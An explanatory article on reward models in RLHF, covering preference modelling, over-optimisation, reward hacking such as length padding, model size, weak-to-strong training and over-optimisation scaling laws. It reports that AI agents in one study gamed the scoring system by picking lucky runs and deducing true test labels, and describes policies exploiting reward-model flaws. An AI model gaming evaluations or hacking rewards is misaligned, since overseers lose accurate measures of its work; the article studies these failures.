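# Large and Specialised Reward Models Compared with Small Preference Models

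## What a reward model does and why it was usually small

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. It is usually a language model itself, modified to output a score instead of text. Developers need one because much of what people want from an assistant, such as a clear explanation or a summary that keeps the main point, has no test that a computer can run. So they ask people to judge a sample of answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions in place of human judgements for the rest of the training. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action. Here, each action is a piece of text.

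Training does not need a reward model when a program can check the answer, as in many mathematics and coding exercises. In other cases, the policy learns from the reward model's scores, even when those scores are wrong.

### The training loop

The standard description of the loop comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts. After that the loop itself could start:

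1. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the answer and outputs a score.
3. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

OpenAI ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO) over 256,000 answers in batches of 512. No person reads the answers at this stage, which makes the loop affordable but leaves nobody to overrule a bad score.

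A recent case from OpenAI shows what a bad score can do. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins for no good reason. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch, and that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. A reward signal meant to pick out good answers had given higher scores to creature metaphors, and the habit spread beyond the "Nerdy" setting. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

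### From comparisons to scores

The contractors' rankings contain no scores. They record only which of two answers a person liked better, and a reward model that learns from such comparisons is a preference model. To get from comparisons to numbers, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

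P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 82 times in 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict that people choose each answer half the time.

Training compares these predictions with the recorded choices. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

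loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the person chose A, the loss is −log(0.82), or about 0.20, and if the person chose B, it is −log(0.18), or about 1.70. The loss's gradient with respect to the score gap has size 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the wrong prediction produces a correction more than four times as large.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, and a single score means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that all human judgements fit on a single scale, although people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The researcher Nathan Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF.

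### Scalar and generative reward models

InstructGPT used a scalar reward model. A language model's last layer normally produces the probabilities of the next word, and to build a scalar reward model, a developer replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt and the answer once, and that number is the score. *RRC* (2026), a paper on turning written verdicts into rewards, uses another common name, discriminative reward model.

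A generative reward model keeps its ability to write. It receives a prompt and usually two answers, and replies with a verdict in text. In the version that Lambert shows, the model is instructed to give an explanation and then a letter: A, B, or C for a tie. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) separates models that output only the verdict from models that write out their reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning takes time because the model has to produce it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time for every comparison. Since the verdict is a letter rather than a score, the developer must either convert verdicts into numbers or choose a training method that accepts pairs directly, as Raychev and colleagues did.

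Neither format is better on every task. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test built from long answers, scalar models led most categories, but generative models did better on reasoning. Most scalar models reached only about 70% on the mathematics questions there. According to Lambert, generative models tend to score below trained scalar models on tests of reward models but are cheaper to set up, since a developer can prompt an existing model.

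### Best-of-N, KL divergence and over-optimisation

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The policy generates N answers to one prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If four answers score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the user gets the second. If the developer then trains the policy on the answers kept this way, the method is called rejection sampling.

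Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and researchers measure the size of the change with the KL divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over the answers the trained policy generates, where p is an answer's probability under the trained policy and q is its probability under the starting policy. It is zero when the policy has not changed. Best-of-N also has a KL divergence, because selecting the highest-scoring answers changes how likely each answer is to be output, but it can never exceed log N, which is about 2.8 for the best of 16 answers. Researchers can therefore compare how much each method improves quality at the same KL divergence.

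Most RLHF systems also charge the policy for moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI project from which InstructGPT took its method, used this reward:

R = r(answer) − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.02 × 2.3, or about 0.05 points. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the policy from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model saw in training.

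The second reason reflects the method's main weakness, which is that a reward model learns human judgement from limited data and is least accurate on answers unlike those in the data. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies more and more strongly against one reward model and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted quality stayed high, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Training past the point where a rising score still means better answers is called over-optimisation.

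Reward hacking means using tricks that raise the reward model's score. Adding length is an old one. When people improved a summary with an edit that made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a model can raise its score by padding.

### Tests without a policy

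Training a policy to test a reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually start with a fixed test. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Static accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, and random guessing would get 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, and most come from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the first version. One part asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises a reward model that ranks one right answer far above another.

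When labels are matters of taste, a reward model's accuracy has a ceiling well below 100%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' labels predicted the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, so there was little left to gain on that measure.

Malik and colleagues also ran 113 reward models through best-of-16 sampling and found a high correlation, 0.87, between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies of about the same quality, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different starting model than the policy. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models had already met this problem in practice. The *Qwen2.5 Technical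 Report* (2024) warns that a higher score on such benchmarks does not necessarily go with a better trained model. The difference between the two methods is probably partly because best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning keeps changing it towards answers that no fixed test contains.

### What "large" means

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and 6B means six billion of them. A model's total parameter count largely determines how much memory it needs. Its active parameter count includes only the parameters it uses for each token, and determines most of the computation needed to run it.

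In a dense model, the total and active parameter counts are the same. In a mixture-of-experts model they differ widely, because a small component sends each token to only a few blocks of parameters. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists some examples: DeepSeek R1 has 671B total parameters and 37B active, Reflection's Beam has 501B and 23B, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has 594B and 17B. A dense 72B reward model has about an eighth of Inkling 2 Small's total parameters but needs roughly four times the arithmetic per token. Which model counts as larger depends on whether the developer is short of memory or computing time.

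Whether a reward model counts as small also depends on the size of the policy it trains. InstructGPT's 6B-parameter reward model was more than four times as large as the smallest policy it trained (1.3B) and about one twenty-ninth the size of the largest (175B). People who call it small are comparing it with the 175B policy.

### How the small reward model became common

In OpenAI's early summarisation work, published in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model as large as the policy. They also measured how size affected accuracy, using seven reward models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1%. With all the data, the 6.7B model was already close to the accuracy of a single person.

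For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters against one 6B reward model. They decided against a 175B reward model because its training was less stable, although it could have reached a lower loss on held-out comparisons. The instability was also a problem for PPO's value function, a separate network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer is likely to earn, because the team used the reward model as its starting point. A 175B reward model would therefore also have required a 175B value function.

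PPO uses four models: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. With a 175B policy, these total about 362B parameters if the reward model and value function are 6B each, and 700B if all four are full size. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of settings and "led to equally strong PPO models". Using the same reward model throughout also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

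These reasons were sensible in 2022, but they were tied to the conditions of the time. The equal results came from early experiments on the policies then in use, and two of the other reasons, instability and the value function, concern one training set-up. Even then the evidence was mixed. A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported on preference models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies of every size twice, once against a 52B preference model and once against one the same size as the policy, and scored the results with separate preference models trained on the other half of the data. Larger preference models remained more reliable during training. The small matched ones eventually produced poor policies,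 at least as scored by the 52B test model, though the team cautioned that its training and test models might share blind spots.

Bai and colleagues also found that their final preference model became less accurate as the answers it compared got better. It picked the answer people preferred 74% of the time when the answers came from the early models, 70% when they came from best-of-N sampling and 67% when they came from models that had been through RLHF. A reward model that is accurate enough for one generation of policies may therefore not be accurate enough for the next.

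Lambert cites an estimate that training after the initial pre-training stage, most of it reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Beam's reinforcement learning run produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks, compared with the 256,000 answers scored in InstructGPT's loop. If a run that large depends on a reward model, an expensive one adds seriously to the cost, but a weak one that spoils the run wastes the money spent on it. Some developers now pay for reward models as large as the policy, and others build specialised ones for a single field such as code, medicine or mathematical proof.

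Early results are mixed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports better policies from a 72B reward model than from a 7B one, and the 7B model tended to reward longer answers. Raychev and colleagues also found gains from larger reward models, even ones larger than the policy, but the reward models most accurate on a fixed test often trained worse policies. Only experiments that train a policy and evaluate it can therefore show whether a larger or more specialised reward model trains a better one, and at what cost.

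## Training a strong reward model on a weaker judge's labels

If a judge often picks the worse answer, a large reward model trained on that judge's labels may only copy the mistakes more faithfully than a small one would. But the large model may also have learned in pre-training to tell good answers from bad, so that rough labels are enough to train it to score them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training strong models on labels from much weaker ones. The weak models stood in for human judges, who increasingly have to compare answers they cannot fully check.

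### Why comparisons get harder to label

Better policies write answers that take more work to judge, partly because the answers are longer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preferred answer averages 56 tokens in the Anthropic Helpful comparisons (Bai and colleagues, 2022) and 389 in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 (2025). The two collections also differ in their prompts and annotators, so better policies explain only part of the increase. Technical content also makes answers harder to judge. Burns and colleagues give the extreme example of a million lines of complicated code, where no person could reliably tell whether the program follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

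Training also removes the mistakes that judges notice, because answers containing them lose comparisons. The mistakes that judges miss are not penalised, so they make up a growing share of those that remain.

The two answers in a comparison also become closer in quality, since both now come from a capable model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the better answer 82% of the time when the score gap is 1.5, so two people choosing independently agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). When the gap is 0.2, people prefer the better answer 55% of the time, and two people agree 50.5% of the time, barely above chance.

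Studies also find that human judges agree less when answers are close in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts compare long research answers from six systems, several of them close in quality. Agreement was much higher when the comparison was limited to three clearly different systems. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories by closely matched frontier models and agreed barely more than half the time. Even one person's choices are unstable when the answers are close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They made the same choice 73.9% of the time if they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better.

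Developers can give judges more help, such as expert-written criteria or a model trained to check a verifier's criticisms. Without such help, a larger reward model has to learn from increasingly noisy labels.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

How often annotators agree gives a rough estimate of the highest score a reward model can reach on their labels. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

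agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two annotators agree 73% of the time, their error rate e is about 0.16. A perfect reward model would then match a single annotator's label only about 84% of the time. That is still more often than the 73% for a second annotator, who also makes mistakes.

The 73% is close to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. Ouyang and colleagues found 77.3% agreement in a separate group that supplied no training data, which would raise the ceiling to 87%. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, found average agreement of only 67.0% across 11 kinds of task, although its annotators had passed a screening test on easy comparisons.

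The 84% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every pair is equally hard. If annotators instead never erred on easy pairs and guessed at random on hard ones, agreement of 73% would mean that 54% of the pairs are hard, and a perfect reward model would score only 73%. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with the contractors who labelled their training data 72.4% of the time. They may have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it, and it is impossible to tell which from the agreement rate alone.

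Annotators may also make the same mistakes. If they all like longer answers, they agree with each other more often than their accuracy would predict, and a reward model that copies this bias can outscore a perfect one. Some comparisons may have no single right answer. One annotator in the story study favoured the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred their non-reasoning counterparts. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* attributes much of the disagreement to people giving different weights to the same qualities.

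The kind of labelling error matters as much as the error rate. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias shared across the labels pushes the reward model in the same direction every time.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on the labels it produced. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels. For reward modelling, the "true" labels were people's recorded choices, which are noisy.

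Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the large model's advantage that survives the weak labels:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is calculated from three accuracies on the same test. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on true labels and 63% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 3 of the 15 percentage points, so PGR is 20%. A PGR of 0% means the strong model trained on weak labels is no more accurate than the weak model, and 100% means it is as accurate as it would be with true labels.

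All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. The team tried 22 language classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, along with chess puzzles and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What the fixes did |
|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size. Bootstrapping: small gains |
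| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Bootstrapping: clear gains, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%; almost never above 20% | Bootstrapping: no gain. Extra training on the answers' text: 10 to 20 points more |

Reward modelling had the poorest results. The large reward models beat their teachers, but usually by only about a tenth of the margin that the same models achieved when trained on human labels. Results were not much better even when the teacher and student were close in size.

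Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones, with each model labelling data for the next larger one. This worked in chess, where PGR had fallen as the jumps grew. In reward modelling, PGR was about as low for small jumps as for large ones, so there was little to gain from smaller steps.

The confidence loss lets the student's answer override the teacher's label. The training target becomes a mixture of the weak label and the student's current answer, with up to 75% of the weight on the student's answer. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's answer is "yes", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. The method also requires a rough estimate of how often each label should occur, so it suits tasks with a few fixed categories.

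An extra step before the training on weak labels helped reward modelling most. The team trained the large model to predict the text of the answers in the comparison data, both good and bad, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This was meant to make the features that separate good answers from bad ones more prominent inside the model. The gain of 10 to 20 points remained even when the comparison was with a model trained on true labels after the same step. But some of the answers may have come from people or from stronger models, so the step may have supplied information that a weak judge could not.

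Stopping early also helped. When the gap in size was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once, because it had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment added about 5 points, and combining this with the extra training brought PGR to 30–40%. But finding the best moment takes true labels, which a developer in this position would not have. Even with that help, the reward models trained on weak labels lost more than half of their advantage. Burns and colleagues did not establish why reward modelling did so much worse than the language tasks.

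### Weak models' errors and human errors

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a small model may be a poor stand-in for a human judge. Language models learn by predicting human writing, so a strong one can probably predict which answer a person will choose, including when the person is wrong. It hasn't been trained in the same way to predict a small model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. If human errors are easier to copy than a small model's, the 2023 results are too optimistic.

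The team replied with a concession and a series of tests on the language tasks. In one test, they added a sentence to each prompt stating the weak model's label, which made the label trivial to copy. PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to under 5% with the confidence loss. In another, they used simple classifiers to compare two kinds of label error at the same error rate. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but ended up hardly better than its teacher when it could reproduce the errors exactly.

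On balance, these tests support the objection. The team also placed all the errors on the longest examples, and the students learned those errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. A human preference for long answers could be just as easy to learn. Burns and colleagues defended their set-up as closer to the real problem than earlier experiments, in which people supervised models weaker than themselves. They suggested checking the set-up by having third-grade children supervise a strong model.

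### Weak labels for preference data since 2023

Later results on preference data are often better, but they vary widely. Le and colleagues trained 8B reward models on labels from 1B and 1.7B models. On Anthropic Helpful, a Llama student scored 72.60%, compared with 69.47% for its teacher and 72.64% for the same model trained on true labels, a PGR of almost 99%. On HelpSteer3, a Qwen student scored 72.68%, below its teacher's 75.74%. On a set of safety comparisons, the larger Qwen model trained on true labels beat the teacher by only 0.08 points, so the student's gain of 0.82 points produced a PGR of about 1,000%. PGR is not very informative when the gap is that small. In these experiments, a much larger reward model often gained only a few points even with true labels.

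Le and colleagues also tested each reward model on comparisons from other collections. The Llama student trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 scored 75.74% on HelpSteer3 but only 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful. The same model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels reached only 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, so the weak labels explain only part of the drop. Averaged over all such transfers, students trained in the plain way scored 6.37 points below a model trained on the target collection's own true labels. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 of those points and the change of collection for the other 5.22. A penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to their pre-trained state cut the weak labels' share to 0.23 points and added about 14% to training time.

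Other researchers have tried to get more out of the labels by using the reliable ones more. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small models, one with only 125 million parameters, on part of a human-labelled collection and had them label the rest. They then trained larger policies directly on those labels, without a separate reward model. Each comparison received a weight based on the gap between the small model's two scores:

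weight = 2 × (sigmoid(gap) − 0.5)

A gap of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.64 and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10, so comparisons with small gaps have little influence on training. This method, with human labels for only 20% of the data, beat standard training on all the human labels. Keeping only the 30% of comparisons on which the small model was most confident also beat full human labels. One explanation is that a model trained on many people's choices averages out some of their random errors, and the filter then drops the pairs with the least reliable labels. The evidence is limited because another reward model judged the results and Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

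Agreement among annotators can serve the same purpose. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it as a measure of how strong a preference was, which raised a reward model's RewardBench score by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The method matched the final score of Bradley–Terry training with about 30% fewer comparisons. The time annotators took to answer was not a useful signal.

A strong reward model can also be trained without a weak judge. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model generates its own labels, chosen for consistency with one another, and then trains on them. The researchers built a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. This is stronger evidence than the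 reward model's test accuracy because it measures the resulting policy. It suggests that a capable model can supply much of what it would have learned from human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the method to moral judgements, where a reward model trained without human labels reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to that of one trained with them.

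The highest performance gap recovered (PGR) on a wide mix of preference data comes from methods that AI agents found. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a 0.5B teacher, a 4B student and a set of chat comparisons. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each comparison, combines that with the student's initial preference, and trains the student on the corrected labels.

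The 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring system without limit, and some used it to pick lucky training runs or to work out the true labels of individual test items. Tests on new data are more informative. The best method, which the agents had developed on chat, also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences on that data were too weak to correct many labels. The team had only asked it to choose A or B in a single token, and suspects that letting it reason first would elicit more of its knowledge.

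## Over-optimisation measured against a synthetic judge

Most weak-to-strong experiments score reward models on fixed comparisons, which do not show how far a developer can safely optimise a policy. Finding that out means measuring the true quality of answers at many points during training, which takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model and treated its scores as the true quality.

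### The gold judge and its proxies

The team worked at OpenAI and reused the InstructGPT set-up. InstructGPT's 6B reward model served as the fixed judge, or gold judge. The reward models under test, called proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

1. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold judge scored both answers, and the team recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. Of 100,000 such comparisons, 90,000 went into training and 10,000 into testing.
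3. The team trained a proxy on the comparisons and optimised a 1.2B policy against it, either with best-of-N sampling or with PPO.
4. The gold judge scored the resulting answers, but its scores played no part in the optimisation.

The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one.

The paper illustrates the effect on a single prompt with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a 12M proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a confused answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly to a peak and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

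### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described these curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is convenient because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change while the reward grows in proportion to the change. Bai and colleagues had used this argument in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why reward rose almost linearly with d in their runs.

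The two laws are:

Best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In both laws, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation reduces the gain. Each method has its own fitted values, so an α from one law cannot be used in the other.

For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope is zero. Substituting this distance into the law gives a peak score of α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice the peak distance, d = α/β, the answers score no better than the starting policy's.

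For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At that point the bracketed term in the law equals β, so the peak score is β × e^(α/β − 1).

Suppose that α is 1 and that a better reward model lowers β from 0.25 to 0.20. Gao and colleagues used the formula KL = log N − (N − 1)/N to turn distances into numbers of candidates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of reward model ensembles, points out that the formula is, strictly speaking, an upper bound.

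| β | Peak distance d | KL divergence | Candidates at the peak | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.00 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |

Most of the improvement comes without the extra sampling. The better reward model already reaches a gold score of 1.20 with 150 candidates, and about 1,250 more add only 0.05. The weaker reward model's gold score falls with more candidates, to 0.94 at 1,400.

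Under the reinforcement learning law, the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so the same proportional cut in β can raise it more. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1.

The best-of-N law is well supported. The team chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning law is less well supported. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must fail near the start of training, but the team kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested the reinforcement learning law on methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts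 as the gold score, the law had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N law, did about as well.

Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-N sampling did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, and had much the same effect as stopping early. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on its training settings.

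### How size and data change the curve

Gao and colleagues' main comparison varied only the size of the proxy reward model, unlike later sweeps inside full training recipes. As the proxy grew, β fell roughly logarithmically with parameter count under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The α for best-of-N also changed smoothly with size, but for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every proxy from 3M to 3B parameters.

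If α doesn't depend on reward model size, policies trained against a small and a large reward model improve at nearly the same rate at first, and differ only later, when the small one's curve bends down. A small reward model would therefore look good enough in a short training run. This may partly explain why InstructGPT's team saw no benefit from going beyond 6B, though nobody has tested this.

Gao and colleagues linked the two coefficients to two kinds of error, both forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One is random noise. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, then picking the highest proxy score partly means picking lucky noise. With normally distributed scores, the expected gold gain for each point of proxy gain is

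Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, each point gained in the proxy score corresponds on average to a gain of 0.8 points in the gold score. Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot make the gold score fall.

The judge's score falls only if the proxy is wrong in a consistent direction on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length in answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues attributed most of β to errors like this, and took its decline in larger proxies as a sign that larger proxies extrapolate better.

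Training a 12M proxy on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though α and β followed no clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that, larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. The loss on test comparisons was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000, where guessing gives 0.693.

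The laws also predict the effect of collecting fresh labels during training. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should be βd log k higher than with a single stage. In the example with β = 0.4, two stages would raise the score at the old peak's distance from 1.79 to about 3.03. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the stage distances sum to d. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

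### A larger policy against the same reward model

To test whether a stronger policy finds a reward model's flaws sooner, Gao and colleagues optimised a 6B policy and a 1.2B policy against the same 12M proxy. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from the optimisation. The two gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score, which shows how far the policy has exploited the proxy, was nearly identical for both policies. A 3B proxy gave similar results.

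So in this range, a small reward model was less useful to a larger policy, which had less to learn from it, but it was no easier to exploit. Two policy sizes are thin evidence for a trend. Both policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expected that their laws might break down for policies that could.

Rafailov and colleagues found that policy size had a clear effect. Their 1B policy began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B policy was much less prone to it. The two findings are compatible because, in the methods Rafailov and colleagues studied, the policy also acts as its own reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

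### The same test with human data

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation without a gold judge. They split the human comparisons in half and trained a "train" preference model on one half and a "test" preference model on the other. Each policy learned from the train model, and both models scored its answers. If both scores rise, the improvement probably reflects something in the human data, but if only the train score rises, the policy is exploiting quirks of the train model.

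When the train and test preference models both had 52B parameters, their scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model gave the higher score, and the gap widened. Bai and colleagues also scored every policy with test models of all seven sizes. At 200,000 samples, the larger test models separated the policies more clearly, which they counted as further evidence that larger preference models are more robust. This result is better evidence of sensitivity than of robustness, because a preference model can distinguish policies well and still have flaws that a policy can exploit.

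The main evidence for larger preference models is that policies trained against small matched ones scored poorly, but several details weaken it. Almost all the comparisons came from 52B models, so the answers of small policies were unfamiliar to every preference model. Some of the small runs became unstable, and the team cut them short. Answers were also limited to 32 tokens, which leaves little room for padding or for the elaborate formatting that policies often use to win reward.

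For their final models, Bai and colleagues also had people compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. The preference model's scores considerably overstated the improvement. A significant part of the excess arose because the conversations people held with the models differed from the training prompts, rather than because the policy exploited the preference model.

### A ceiling set by the amount of data

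In Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, doubling the number of comparisons raised a preference model's accuracy about twice as much as doubling its parameters. Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data on the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, which they revised in September 2026, propose one:

largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

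Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Best-of-N sampling with a perfect judge takes the highest of N such draws, and its KL divergence is close to log N for large N, which gives the K in the formula. The M comes from the number of comparisons in the data. In the theory, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so even an ideal method can do no better than find the best relevant answer among those 2M. The gain from doing so grows with the square root of log(pM).

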